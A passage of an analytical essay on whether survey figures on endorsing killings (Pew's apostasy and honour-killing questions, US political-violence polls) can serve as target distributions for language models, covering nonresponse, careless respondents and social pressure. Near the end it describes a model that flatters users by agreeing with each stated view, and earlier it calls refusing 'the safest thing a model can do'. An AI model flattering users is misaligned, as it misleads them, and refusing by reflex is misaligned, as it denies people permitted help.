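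Even the correct pooled figure is a poor target for most purposes, because none of the six countries is close to 50%. Malaysia comes nearest, at 58%. A model that favoured execution half the time would be wrong by 38 points for Egyptian Muslims and 34 points for Indonesian Muslims. This is a real case of the problem that Wu and Bodhwani illustrated with two invented groups.

Empethop applied the 39% to an estimated 954 million Muslim adults worldwide, which gives 376 million people in favour. The surveyed countries hold about 63% of those adults. Empethop suspects that support is somewhat higher in the countries where Pew could not run the survey or left this question out. That may be right, but a developer who wants to build a target distribution for "the world's Muslims" needs measurements, and has none for more than a third of them.

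### Scales and combined questions

The target distribution keeps a separate share for every answer, so a cut-off for which answers count as endorsing a killing matters only when a researcher reports a single endorsement rate for people or the model.

On the World Values Survey's ten-point terrorism question, counting answers of 3 and above as endorsement, instead of 2 and above, lowers the share of Americans who endorse terrorism from 18% to 11%, although respondents who choose 2 and those who choose 3 may mean nearly the same thing. If a researcher reports that a model endorsed terrorism 11% of the time, the same sentence has to include the cut-off, or readers can't tell whether the model endorsed it more or less often than Americans do.

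Applying the cut-off before building the target is a mistake because it merges answers that differ in strength. The 29% of Egyptian Muslims who endorsed attacks on civilians consists of 11% who answered "often justified" and 18% who answered "sometimes". If the target combines them, a model could pass the test by answering "often" 29% of the time and never answering "sometimes", even though it would give the most extreme answer at more than twice the true rate.

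Combining questions raises a similar difficulty. In Pakistan, 41% of Muslims endorsed relatives killing a woman for sex outside marriage and 34% endorsed relatives killing a man. Empethop counted the people who endorsed at least one of the two and found 42%, so nearly everyone who would excuse killing the man would also excuse killing the woman. Suppose a model matched both questions perfectly but drew each answer independently, as it would if a researcher asked the two questions in separate conversations. It would endorse at least one of the killings in 61% of pairs:

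1 − (1 − 0.41) × (1 − 0.34) = 0.61

The definition covers one query at a time, so the model would satisfy it while still producing many more pairs of answers that include an endorsement than Pakistanis do. A researcher who cares about combinations needs a target for the pair of answers, and can build one only from the data file, because the published tables treat each question separately.

### People who gave no answer

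Among Malaysian Muslims, 58% favour executing apostates and 19% gave no answer. If a researcher drops those who gave no answer and recalculates among the remaining 81%, support rises to 72%. The same step raises support from 75% to 82% in Pakistan, but only from 88% to 90% in Egypt, where hardly anyone failed to answer.

Dropping people who say they don't know or refuse to answer means assuming that they would split like everyone else if they had to choose. That may be reasonable when a respondent has misheard or wants the interview to end. It is hard to defend for a question like this one, where some people may be undecided and others may prefer not to share their opinion. Fear or politeness may also distort the answers people do give, but that is a separate measurement problem. Across the 36 countries that Empethop pooled, about 5.6% did not know and only 0.8% openly refused.

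The definition gives a reason to keep "don't know" answers in the target distribution, since people gave them in reply to the question. A model that matches Malaysian Muslims should therefore say "I don't know", or decline to reply, about one time in five. It would still endorse the penalty in 58% of its replies, so refusing at this rate would not make it safe. Developers may welcome the refusals, since refusing is the safest thing a model can do with such a question.

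The questionnaire text on Empethop shows that Pew's interviewers had codes for "don't know" and "refused" but were told not to read them out. Respondents heard two choices and had to volunteer any other answer. If a researcher gives a model a printed list with "don't know" as a third option, the question is easier than the one Malaysians answered, and the model will probably choose that option more often. Offering the model two options and recording any other answer it gives would match the survey more closely.

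### Answers from 2011 and people today

There is a little evidence on whether people change their minds about the penalty. In the 2010 poll by Pew Research Center, support was 84% in Egypt, 86% in Jordan and 76% in Pakistan, all within 4 points of the later survey. The Egyptian result is especially informative because the country's mood changed sharply during this period. In a separate series of polls by Pew Research Center (2013), the share of Egyptians satisfied with the way things were going was 28% in 2010, 65% in 2011 and 30% in 2013. Support for executing apostates barely moved while satisfaction more than doubled, so Egypt's 88% in the later survey was probably not a product of the revolution.

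Nigeria shows why a single survey percentage can be an unreliable target. Pew's 2008–2009 survey found that 29% of Nigerian Muslims favoured the penalty, and the 2010 survey found 51%. Opinion could have shifted that much in a year or two, though that would be surprising. The later survey asked about making the penalty law in Nigeria, while the earlier one asked only whether people favoured it, and the two samples may have reached different parts of a divided country. Whatever the reason, a developer who used either figure as the target would be 22 points away from the other, and could not have predicted that gap from one survey's margin of error.

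There is no evidence about the views of people who have become adults since 2011, so we can only calculate limits on overall support. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of Egyptian Muslim adults in 2026 were too young for the 2011 survey (a population table would give the real share), and that everyone else has kept the same opinion. If none of the younger adults favour the penalty, support today is 59%, and if all of them do, it is 92%. A majority supports it even in the first case, but the range is much too wide for a model to match.

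Pew Research Center found little difference by age in support for sharia as official law in most countries, but Muslims aged 35 and over were more likely to want it than younger ones by 12 points in Jordan and Tunisia and 22 points in Lebanon. These gaps may not mean that support for the death penalty for apostasy will fall as generations replace each other, because Egyptians who didn't want sharia favoured the penalty more than those who did. A researcher would do better to tabulate the apostasy answers by age from the data file, though even that would describe people who were young in 2011 and are now in their thirties and forties.

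The safest course is to include the survey date in the population's name. Researchers can then test a model against "Egyptian Muslims aged 18 and over in late 2011" without guessing what has changed since. However, the test measures how well the model reproduces an old survey, which is fine for a historian but less useful to a company with Egyptian customers.

### A record of the choices

Ratto and colleagues argue that deciding which populations to include and how to weight them is a matter of policy that statistics alone cannot settle, and they want systems to disclose which populations and datasets lie behind an output. For a test like this one the disclosure can be short. Here it is for Egypt:

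- **Question:** whether the respondent favours or opposes "the death penalty for people who leave the Muslim religion", with two options read aloud.
- **Reference population:** Muslims aged 18 and over in 24 of Egypt's 29 governorates, November–December 2011.
- **Base:** all 1,798 Muslims in the sample, with Pew's weights, whatever they thought of sharia.
- **Target:** 88% favour, 10% oppose, 1% no answer. Rounding makes these add up to 99%, so the test itself should use the unrounded shares from the data file.
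- **Pooling:** none. A pooled target would need a list of countries and the weight of each.
- **Endorsing answer:** "favour".
- **Missing answers:** kept as a separate answer, with "don't know" and "refused" combined.
- **Adjustment for age or date:** none.
- **Largest change under another reasonable choice:** counting all Egyptian adults instead of Muslims lowers support to 79%, if no non-Muslim favours the penalty.

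## Checking whether the answers measure support for killing

Pew's 88% for Egypt is the share of respondents who said "favour" to an interviewer. Some may not have been listening, some may have understood the question differently from the pollsters, and some may have said whatever seemed safest. If there were many such respondents, a model that matched the 88% would endorse execution more often than Egyptian Muslims support it.

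Careless answers are a problem because a model that stands in for a population in a simulation is useful only if it reproduces people's opinions, not their carelessness. Read literally, the definition of distributional pluralism ignores this problem, since it concerns the answers people give, and a careless "favour" is still an answer.

Researchers have examined the problem closely in the United States, where most of the apparent support for political violence disappears when it is measured better. Reducing Egypt's figures by the same proportion would be a mistake, partly because careless answers raise a small percentage but lower a very large one.

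### Careless answers and vague questions in the United States

Many of the alarming American figures come from a question that the researchers Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason devised. It asks how much respondents feel their own party is justified in using violence to advance its political goals. The five answers range from "not at all" to "a great deal", and analysts count every answer except "not at all" as support.

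Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, argue that this design turns inattention into approval. Their reasoning fits in one equation:

measured support = (1 − d) × s + d × r

Here d is the share of respondents who answer at random, s is support among everyone else, and r is the chance that a random answer counts as support. On the five-answer question r is 0.8, because four of the five answers count as support. If nobody supported violence and 31% of respondents answered at random, measured support would be 0.31 × 0.8, or about 25%.

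The word "violence" is also ambiguous. One respondent may think of a punch and another of a murder, so the average of their answers doesn't measure support for either act.

To deal with both problems, Westwood and colleagues ran four survey experiments with about 4,900 Democrats and Republicans in 2021. In the first, which began two days after the attack on the US Capitol, people read a news story about a driver who hit supporters of the other party with his car. In the second and third, they read an invented story about a political murder in Iowa. The researchers then asked which state the event had happened in, a detail the story had mentioned several times, and classed anyone who got it wrong as disengaged. The table shows how many people called the political attack justified.

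| Study | Act | All respondents (%) | Named the state correctly (%) | Got the state wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,002 people) | Driving into people | 21 | 12 | 38 |
| 2 (1,023 people) | Murder | 10 | 4 | 34 |
| 3 (1,863 people) | Murder | 10 | 6 | 28 |

In data from Westwood and colleagues, between 19% and 31% of respondents misidentified the state where the incident they read about took place, and these respondents account for much of the apparent approval. In the first study, disengaged respondents who had to choose between "justified" and "unjustified" split nearly evenly, as they would if they answered at random.

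People who called the murder justified did not necessarily want the killer to go free. Among attentive respondents, 99% in the second study and 97% in the third wanted the suspect to face criminal charges. The fourth study asked 1,009 people to sentence a fictional man convicted of a political crime. Close to half chose community service for vandalism, but only 2.6% of attentive respondents chose it for murder.

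The median estimate of support for violence was 18.5% in earlier surveys and 2.9% in the new ones. Part of that gap reflects different questions, because the earlier surveys asked about violence in general and the new ones asked about particular assaults and murders. Someone who would excuse a brawl but not a shooting could truthfully endorse violence in general and reject a particular murder. The murder figures are the relevant ones for a test about killing, and they are in the low single digits among respondents who were paying attention.

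Kalmoe and Mason did not accept the correction. In their July 2022 letter, *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence*, they say that their own book already shows how much the answers depend on detail, with violent responses ranging from 1% (people reporting their own physical aggression in politics) to 80% (approval of the violence of the American Revolution). They also object to the attention check. They argue that the state's name is a minor detail in a 100-word passage and that aggressive people are more likely both to miss such details and to endorse violence, so excluding everyone who fails the check may exclude sincere supporters. They add that the original article's appendix mislabelled the states.

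This is a good objection to excluding inattentive respondents, but Westwood and colleagues also calculated estimates that included everyone. In the third study, the 95% interval for support for the murder among attentive respondents ran from 1.8% to 4.2%. If true support among inattentive respondents could be anything from 0% to 100%, the interval for the whole sample widens to between 0.9% and 25%. If support in that group is at most 20%, roughly the median of the earlier estimates, the upper end falls to 6.9%. An estimate near 25% therefore requires assuming that practically every inattentive respondent sincerely supports political murder.

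*Reply to Kalmoe and Mason*, by Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues, reports that a separate team found the same upward bias using a different attention check and different questions. It also cites follow-up questions in Kalmoe and Mason's book, where people who endorsed violence said they had been thinking of anything from property crime to assault, and some had not been thinking of violence at all. Three of the original researchers, Tyler, Grimmer and Westwood (2024), later conceded part of the methodological point in *A Statistical Framework to Engage the Problem of Disengaged Survey Respondents*, which shows that simply excluding people who fail a check can also introduce bias. After adjusting for that, they still found lower support for political violence than published estimates had reported.

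Later evidence mostly favours the lower figures. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from Ohio State's IDEA, describes a study by Ryan Kennedy in which an AI interviewer asked people the usual yes-or-no questions and then asked what they had meant. Most "yes" answers came from misunderstandings. Respondents had taken "force" to mean legal pressure or soldiers acting as police, or were thinking of historical struggles abroad. The institute contrasts this result with a *Politico* report from the same week, in which 24% of people said violence was justified in some instances, and with other studies in which about 3% supported current political violence in the United States. Answers became more polarised after the follow-up questions, so the questions may have changed some people's views as well as clarified them.

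Verasight's *Views on political violence* (2026), a small poll, asked 504 adults about a specific act, physically assaulting someone for a political cause the respondent agrees with. About 7% called it acceptable and 86% unacceptable. Assault is less serious than murder, so one would expect a figure somewhat above the 2.9% for murder.

*Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence*, which covers 2022 to 2024, defines "force or violence" for respondents as physical force strong enough to cause pain or injury. This definition excludes lawsuits but covers everything from a hard shove to a killing. According to UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026), a national survey of more than 8,000 adults found that attitudes were largely stable from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though the share who thought political violence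 was justified in at least some circumstances rose slightly.

No correction removes all the noise. Blatte and Schaffner (2026), in *Surviving the screens*, found that a small percentage of respondents in the Cooperative Election Study, a high-quality American survey, were inattentive but had still passed its checks. When the true level of support is 2% or 3%, these respondents could account for a good part of the measured support.

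### Bogus respondents and face-to-face interviews

In online opt-in polls, people sign themselves up, often for money or other rewards, and some rush through without trying to answer truthfully. Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020) examined more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*. They classed 4% to 7% of the interviews from opt-in sources as bogus, but only 1% of those from panels recruited by post from random addresses. Bogus respondents tended to approve of whatever they were asked about, with 78% approving of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% approving of Barack Obama's health care law.

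That habit is especially damaging when a question is about a rare and shocking opinion. In December 2023 an opt-in poll reported that 20% of American adults under 30 agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth". When Pew Research Center put the same statement to its own randomly recruited panel, 3% of that age group agreed, according to *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results, especially for young people* (2024). In an earlier opt-in survey, 12% of respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

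Screening reduces bogus answers but does not eliminate them. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) put four trap questions to 11,114 opt-in respondents. One asked whether they had ever visited the International Space Station, and 10% said they had. Removing everyone who failed any of the four cut the share who said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 other questions from 7% to 1%. Matching respondents to voter records made the problem worse, because it mostly removed genuine respondents who had declined to give their names.

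These findings give little reason to doubt Pew's surveys of Muslims. Mercer writes that polls whose respondents are recruited offline by random sampling are generally immune to bogus respondents. In Egypt, interviewers chose each household and the adult to interview in person, so nobody could sign up for a reward, take the survey twice or answer from another country.

People interviewed at their front door may still answer at random because they are bored or confused, but the published figures put a rough upper limit on how many did. Anyone choosing at random among the four answers to Pew's honour-killing questions would choose "often" or "sometimes" half the time. Since only 5% of Jordanian Muslims endorsed killing a man, at most about 10% can have answered at random. Their answers would account for at most 5 of the 41 percentage points of support for killing a woman.

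For the apostasy question, the equation from the American research gives a different result. There are two answers, so r is 0.5, and random answers pull any figure towards one half. If a tenth of Egyptian respondents had answered at random, support among the rest would be:

(0.88 − 0.10 × 0.5) / 0.90 = 0.92

Careless answers would have made Egyptian support look lower than it was. Westwood and colleagues note that such answers lower measured support, rather than raising it, when true support is above the rate that random answering produces. Automatic agreement would also have made little difference. Even if a tenth of the sample had said "favour" to every policy on the list, 87% of the others would still have favoured the penalty.

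Random answers alone could produce low figures. If 4% of the Kazakh Muslims surveyed chose at random, they could account for all of the 2% who endorsed attacks on civilians. In the World Values Survey's American data, about 4% chose 6 or higher on the ten-point terrorism scale, which would happen with no sincere supporters if 8% of respondents picked numbers at random.

### Fear, piety and shame

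Carelessness is fairly easy to model because careless respondents don't favour any particular answer. Social pressure is harder to model because it pushes people towards the answer they think the listener approves of, which varies by place and by question.

In Egypt, social pressure probably raised reported support for the death penalty for apostasy. A respondent who opposed the penalty had to tell a stranger that he disagreed with what many of his neighbours regarded as a religious rule, and he might have worried that the interviewer would take him for an apostate. Piety could also raise reported support, even among respondents who weren't afraid, because someone who has never wished a convert dead may still feel that a good Muslim has to say "favour" when asked about a penalty he believes his religion prescribes.

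Shame can lead people to understate their support for killing. A man who thinks his cousin was right to kill her daughter may know that it is legally murder and tell an educated interviewer from the capital that such killings are never justified. Blair, Fair and colleagues, in *Poverty and Support for Militant Politics*, describe this pressure in Pakistan, where respondents can infer an interviewer's class, ethnicity and sect from a name and an accent, and may be wary of expressing sympathy for militants to someone of higher status.

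The direct answers alone can't show which pressure is stronger. Survey researchers have two main ways to find out without making anyone openly state their view.

A list experiment hides each person's answer inside a count. Suppose that a pollster divides 1,000 people at random into two groups of 500. The first group hears four unremarkable policies, such as longer school days or a new bus route, and each person says how many of the four he favours, without saying which. The second group hears the same four plus the death penalty for leaving Islam. If the first group favours 2.1 policies on average and the second favours 2.7, the extra item must account for the difference:

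2.7 − 2.1 = 0.6

So an estimated 60% favour the penalty, although the pollster cannot tell which respondents they are. If 88% of a similar sample had said "favour" when asked directly, the 28-point gap would suggest that many had overstated their support. If the second group's average had instead been 3.05, the estimate would be 95%, and some supporters would have been too embarrassed to say so when asked directly.

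The method assumes that people count honestly and that the fifth item doesn't change how they feel about the other four. Anyone who favours all five reveals their support for the fifth, so designers choose items that few people would accept together. The method is also imprecise. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of about 1, the margin of error on that 60% is around 12 points, compared with 3 points for a direct question to the same 1,000 people.

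An endorsement experiment is even more indirect. In April and May 2009, interviewers for Blair and colleagues questioned 6,000 adults face to face in Pakistan's four main provinces, with women interviewing women and men interviewing men. Everyone rated four real policies: polio vaccination, reform of the legal code for the tribal areas, redrawing the border with Afghanistan, and making religious schools teach maths and science. Half the respondents heard only the policies. The other half also heard that a militant group supported each one, with groups matched to policies at random. Because respondents were assigned to the two halves at random, any difference in the ratings must come from how people felt about the militants.

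On a scale from 0 to 1, the policies averaged about 0.80 without an endorsement. An endorsement from the Afghan Taliban lowered the rating by 0.015, from Kashmiri militant groups by 0.011 and from al-Qaeda by 0.010. The drop of 0.008 for sectarian groups was too small to distinguish from chance. Pakistanis were therefore mildly hostile to the militants on average, and the poor were more hostile than the middle class. Among the urban poor, dislike was nearly three times as strong in districts that had suffered violence.

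People were also more willing to answer the endorsement questions. When interviewers asked directly about the effect of al-Qaeda's actions on its cause, 22% gave no answer, compared with at most 7.6% on any endorsement question. Blair and colleagues admit that a lower refusal rate doesn't prove that the answers were more honest, but they think any other explanation for the lower rate would be contorted.

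These results are compatible with Pew's finding that 13% of Pakistani Muslims endorsed attacks on civilians, but they can't confirm the number. The experiment measured whether people liked certain organisations, which do other things besides killing. A target distribution also requires percentages, and a drop of 0.015 in a policy's rating can't be converted into a percentage of people who approve of something.

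Published list or endorsement experiments on apostasy or honour killing are hard to find, although some may exist. A related study, *Who Supports Honor-Based Violence in the Middle East?*, surveyed 1,050 adult citizens of Kuwait by telephone. It used short fictional cases and randomized the order of the questions to reduce the pressure to give a respectable answer, and it still found considerable support for violence in the name of honour. Such support is therefore unlikely to be only a by-product of blunt questions. But respondents still had to give their own opinions aloud, which a list experiment would not require.

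### What another pollster found on honour killing

If Pew's figures measured a fixed opinion, a second pollster should get similar figures in the same places. The research network Arab Barometer asked about honour killing in a survey for BBC News Arabic between late 2018 and spring 2019. The New Arab reports the shares who considered such killings acceptable, and the table shows them beside Pew's figures for four of the places that both surveys covered.

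| Place | Pew, 2011–2012: relatives killing a woman is often or sometimes justified (% of Muslims) | Arab Barometer, 2018–2019: honour killing is acceptable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 41 | 21 |
| Lebanon | 41 | 8 |
| Palestinian territories | 37 | 8 |
| Tunisia | 28 | 8 |

Arab Barometer's figures are between a fifth and a half of Pew's. The interview method can't explain the difference, because Arab Barometer also interviewed people face to face. Statista's *Arab respondents on homosexuality MENA 2019* (2019) records this method, along with a sample of about 2,400 people per country and a margin of error of 3 points. It also notes that the Palestinian data came only from the West Bank.

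Part of the gap may arise because Pew's figures cover only Muslims, while Arab Barometer's cover everyone. This difference matters mainly in Lebanon, where it can't explain the whole gap. Even if only half of Lebanese adults were Muslim and nobody else endorsed the killings, Pew's 41% would imply about 20% for the whole country, well above Arab Barometer's 8%.

The wording probably matters more. Pew offered "sometimes justified" as a moderate answer. Someone who thinks one killing in a hundred is excusable can choose that answer and still call the practice unacceptable. Opinion may also have changed in seven years. Because the wording and the date both changed, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. Equaldex's *Acceptance of homosexuality (Arab countries)* notes that the BBC's publication left out the exact text of the survey's question on homosexuality. If the honour-killing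 text is missing too, nobody can put the same question to a model.

In both surveys, Jordan has the highest figure of these four places or ties for it, and neither survey found a majority in any of them. The percentages themselves are much less reliable. A developer who asked a model one survey's question but took the target from the other survey could be wrong by a factor of five in Lebanon.

### Whether people's answers fit together

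Another check is whether the same people give answers that make sense side by side. In Pakistan, they seem at first not to. Three-quarters of Pakistani Muslims told Pew that non-Muslims in their country were very free to practise their religion, and 96% of those people called this a good thing. That makes 72% of all Pakistani Muslims, while 75% favoured executing people who leave Islam. The two groups have to overlap, because together they exceed the whole sample:

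0.72 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.47

At least 47% of Pakistani Muslims therefore approved of religious freedom for non-Muslims and also wanted apostates executed. The two answers are compatible if sharia applies only to Muslims, which is what Pew found most Pakistani supporters of sharia wanted. On that view, Christians are free to remain Christian, but a Muslim who converts to Christianity breaks a law that applies to him. Many readers will find this idea of freedom indefensible, but holding it doesn't prove that the respondents weren't thinking.

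Egyptian answers also vary in ways that random or automatic replies would not. Large majorities favoured executing apostates and stoning adulterers, but only 12% endorsed relatives killing a man for sex outside marriage. Respondents distinguished legal punishment from killing by a family. The 26-point gap between support for killing a woman and support for killing a man is also hard to attribute to confusion, since interviewers used the same wording for both.

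Answers about sharia in general are less informative. Fair, Littman and Nugent (2018), in *Conceptions of Shari`a and Support for Militancy and Democratic Values*, argue that earlier research gave inconsistent results largely because it treated support for sharia as one thing, when Pakistanis' idea of sharia has several dimensions. Someone who says "I want sharia" does not necessarily approve of a killing. Pew's apostasy question avoids this particular problem by stating the penalty.

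Consistency is limited evidence, because a respondent who is afraid may take care to give answers that fit together. Answers were stable across two Egyptian polls (84% and 88%), but they would also be stable if the same fear were present both times.

### From approving a killing to taking part in one

Even sincere answers express only approval. Someone who approves of a killing might not vote for a law that permits it, order it or carry it out, and very few people take the last step. *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, which reports a national survey of Americans, found that most of those who endorsed political violence were unwilling to engage in it themselves.

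Far more people say honour killing can be justified than commit it. *Making Sense of Honor Killings* (Aksoy and Szekely, 2025) uses a dataset of 126 killings of women in Turkey that newspapers reported from 2010 to 2020 with an explicit honour motive. That is about 11 a year, though newspapers surely missed others. In a Pew survey, 18% of Turkish Muslims said such killings were often or sometimes justified, which would be several million adults. Some respondents to such surveys do have real cases to think of. The paper also cites a survey of a convenience sample in Jordan (people who were easy to reach, not a random selection), in which 28% said they had personally known a victim and 4% reported a killing in their extended family.

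People who would never kill anyone can still protect a relative who does. Kuwait's law reduces the punishment for honour killing, and the Kuwaiti survey measured support for violence in principle separately from support for laws that permit it. Pew asked only whether the killing was justified, so its figures don't show how many people would excuse the killer in court.

The death penalty for apostasy is different because its supporters do not have to commit violence themselves. They would only vote, and if a legislature passed the law, judges and executioners would carry it out. Their opinion can therefore have consequences even if all of them would refuse to hurt a convert. Pew's apostasy question comes closer to this kind of action than the honour-killing question does, but favouring a policy on a list is still easier than choosing a candidate because of it or seeing a neighbour executed.

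Support for executions can also fall when people consider particular cases. The Death Penalty Project's *Indonesians support for the death penalty declines with more rigorous survey methods* reports that Indonesians' support for capital punishment dropped when they heard mitigating circumstances or could choose life in prison. The organisation campaigns on the issue, and the research covered ordinary crimes, not apostasy. But the result resembles the American one, in which most people who called a murder justified in the abstract still wanted the murderer charged. Support for executing a named Egyptian convert with a family and a lawyer might be well under 88%.

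The headline of Sahgal and Townsend (2014), *Four-in-Ten Pakistanis say honor killing of women can be at least sometimes*, makes it easy to assume that the answers measure support for killing. They published the figure the week a pregnant 25-year-old woman was stoned to death in Pakistan, and contrasted it with the prime minister's statement that her death was "unacceptable". But Pew had asked about killings of women in general, more than two years earlier, so its survey could not show how many Pakistanis approved of this one.

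One way to narrow the gap is to see whether people will act on their opinions when doing so costs them money. Bursztyn, Callen and colleagues (2014) did this for anti-American feeling in Pakistan in *A Revealed Preference Approach to the Elicitation of Political Attitudes*. Participants filled in a personality survey and then received an offer that they would lose money by refusing on anti-American grounds. They did not know that anyone was studying their politics. A researcher could hardly do the same for killing, but could let respondents donate part of their payment to a group that campaigns for or against the apostasy penalty.

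### How much error each finding can absorb

Without a list experiment on apostasy, the best available test is to ask how bad the measurement would have to be. If some people who said "favour" secretly opposed the penalty, and nobody concealed support, the share of them needed to bring a majority down to 50% is the distance above 50% divided by the measured figure. For Egypt it is:

(0.88 − 0.50) / 0.88 = 0.43

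| Muslims in | Measured support for executing apostates (%) | Share of supporters who would have to be insincere to bring it down to 50% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 88 | 43 |
| Jordan | 83 | 40 |
| Afghanistan | 79 | 37 |
| Pakistan | 75 | 33 |
| Malaysia | 58 | 14 |

The Egyptian and Jordanian majorities look robust as measures of stated approval. Careless answers can't explain them, and two polls taken about a year apart agree. Fear or piety could account for them only if two in five supporters were concealing opposition. The Pakistani majority is nearly as secure, and the Afghan one would be too if the sample did not over-represent men. Malaysia's majority could disappear if one supporter in seven was insincere, but it could also be understated, because 19% of Malaysian Muslims gave no answer.

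The difference in Jordan between support for killing a woman and support for killing a man also looks reliable, because the same people answered both questions on the same scale. Support for killing the woman was 41% in one survey and 21% in another, so its level looks unreliable. Nobody could judge whether a model matched "Jordanian opinion on honour killing" without knowing the exact question and year.

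Support for attacks on civilians was 40% in the Palestinian territories and 29% in Egypt. These figures are too high to be explained by plausible levels of careless answering, but shame could have lowered them and loyalty to a cause could have raised them. Figures of 1% or 2%, as in Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan, are indistinguishable from noise.

The American figures of around 20% for political violence are the least suitable as targets. They come from a vague question that counts four of its five answer options as support, whereas careful studies of political murder find support of only a few per cent. A model built to match the uncorrected median of 18.5% would endorse political violence about six times as often as one built to match the corrected estimate of 2.9%. Much of that difference would come from respondents who had not read the question properly.

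## Working out what a matching model would say and do

If the survey shares are right, a model matched to Egyptian Muslims of late 2011 would endorse executing apostates 88% of the time when asked Pew's question. What else it would say or do depends on how people use it. We can infer much less from the 88% about the advice it would give than one might expect.

### Answering the survey question

Because the model samples each answer, the number of endorsements of execution varies from one batch of 100 to the next. Its standard deviation is √(100 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 3.2, so most batches would contain between 82 and 94.

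Small shares matter too, because people ask a model the same question many times. If a share s of the population endorses a killing, the chance of at least one endorsing answer in n separate conversations is:

1 − (1 − s)^n

Among Indonesian Muslims, 7% said that attacks on civilians in defence of Islam were often or sometimes justified. For ten conversations the formula gives 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%, so a tester who asked the model the question ten times would be slightly more likely than not to see it endorse such attacks at least once.

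| Endorsing share | At least one endorsement in 10 conversations | In 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (executing apostates, Muslims in Kazakhstan) | 10% | 63% |
| 2.9% (political violence, United States, corrected median) | 25% | 95% |
| 7% (attacks on civilians, Muslims in Indonesia) | 52% | over 99.9% |
| 16% (executing apostates, Muslims in Indonesia) | 83% | over 99.9% |

These percentages overstate the risk to any one person, since an Indonesian who asks once still has a 7% chance of reading an endorsement. They describe what a developer has to expect from a public product. At a share of 1%, a million conversations would produce about 10,000 endorsements. That 1% may consist entirely of survey respondents who weren't listening, but the model's endorsements would look deliberate to readers.

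### "88% favour it" and "I favour it"

A model can convey the Egyptian result by reporting that about 88% of Egyptian Muslims favoured the penalty in a 2011 poll, or by replying "I favour it" in 88 conversations out of 100. Most people who object to the matching model object to the second kind of reply.

Read literally, the definition from Sorensen and colleagues excludes a model that answers with percentages, since no respondent did. But their suggested test compares the model's "estimate" of the distribution with the real one, so a model that printed "88% favour, 10% oppose, 1% no answer" once would pass. Bao and colleagues want the model's sampling behaviour to reflect the division in a population, which requires the model to give the answers themselves rather than percentages. Wu and Bodhwani also define the standard by how often responses occur, but the test in their example compares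 "predicted versus human shares", which a printed forecast could pass.

The equation can't settle this, because y is only a string of words and no term specifies whether the model is asserting those words, predicting them or playing a part. If a user asks "Do you favour the death penalty for people who leave Islam?", the reply "favour" looks like the model's own opinion. If the user first tells the model to answer as an Egyptian Muslim would, the same reply is a character's answer. Some researchers measure the probability that the model assigns to each option instead of reading its written reply. They would get 0.88 for "favour" in both cases, and could not tell from that number whether they had measured an opinion or a forecast.

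Asking for the statistic outright doesn't help either. If the prompt is "What share of Egyptian Muslims favour the penalty?", a model that matched Egyptian Muslims would have to reproduce their guesses. If half of them guessed 50%, the model would have to output 50% half the time. A developer who wants the correct figure needs the model to be accurate, which is a different standard from matching.

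The two tasks also seem to require different abilities, since *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that models describe a group's answers better than they simulate them. Simulation and decisions both require the simulated answer, because a simulated respondent has to answer the question rather than recite poll results, and a judge has to give a verdict rather than announce that 88% of the public would convict.

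### Advising a person

Suppose an Egyptian writes to a chatbot: "I stopped believing two years ago. My brother has found out and says he will tell our father. What should I do?" The 88% figure determines almost nothing about the reply, even though it looks relevant to his situation.

The equation applies to one prompt at a time, and Pew didn't ask anyone this one. Applying the standard would require knowing what Egyptian Muslims would write back to this man, which no survey has measured. Someone who told an interviewer that he favoured the death penalty might advise a frightened stranger to repent, keep quiet or leave the country, and might even help him leave. The survey results would be consistent with every respondent urging the man to hide, or with most of them telling him that he deserved to die.

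Free-text replies are harder to count than choices from a list. Hardly any two people would write the same paragraph, so a researcher has to sort the replies into categories first. The reply "Our scholars prescribe death for this, but your family has no right to touch you, so go somewhere safe tonight" could reasonably be classified as support for the penalty or as safety advice, and a model could match the target under one scheme and fail under the other.

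Sorensen and colleagues list advice under the uses of Overton pluralism rather than distributional pluralism, because language models tend to give confident but inconsistent advice that affects users' decisions. A critic who says that distributional pluralism makes a chatbot tell converts they should die is therefore going beyond both its definition and what Sorensen and colleagues intended. But this is little reassurance to a developer, because distributional pluralism sets no target for the man's question and so gives no guidance on what a good answer would be.

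If a developer ignored that gap and checked only whether 88% of all the model's replies about apostasy favoured the penalty, the result would reveal almost nothing about what the model tells converts. If one user in a thousand had left Islam, the model could tell all of them, or none of them, that they should be executed, and still reach 88% by shifting its replies to everyone else by less than one percentage point. Wu and Bodhwani note more generally that matching a population does not guarantee an appropriate response for any particular user.

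A model could also reach the right total through flattery. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, distinguish the marginal distribution of a model's answers, taken over all users, from the conditional distribution, which is what a user gets after stating a view. A model that agrees with everybody reproduces the range of opinion among its users. If 88 users in 100 arrived in favour of executing apostates, it would endorse execution to those 88 and match the target without telling any of them that they might be wrong. The convert would hear agreement too, which is safer for him than a randomly drawn answer, but the people who might harm him would leave with their view confirmed.

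### Simulating a respondent

Matching looks most defensible when a researcher wants artificial survey respondents, and in that case the data must include answers that endorse killing. But a model can match the distribution of answers to every question and still produce respondents unlike any real people.

In Pakistan, independent draws would overstate the share of people who endorse at least one of the two killings by relatives, and would also distort every combination of answers. 41% endorsed killing the woman, 34% the man, and 42% at least one of them, so 41 + 34 − 42, or 33%, endorsed both. Independent draws would give 0.41 × 0.34, or 14%.

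| Answers about the two killings | Pakistani Muslims (%) | Independent draws (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses both | 33 | 14 |
| Endorses killing the woman only | 8 | 27 |
| Endorses killing the man only | 1 | 20 |
| Endorses neither | 58 | 39 |

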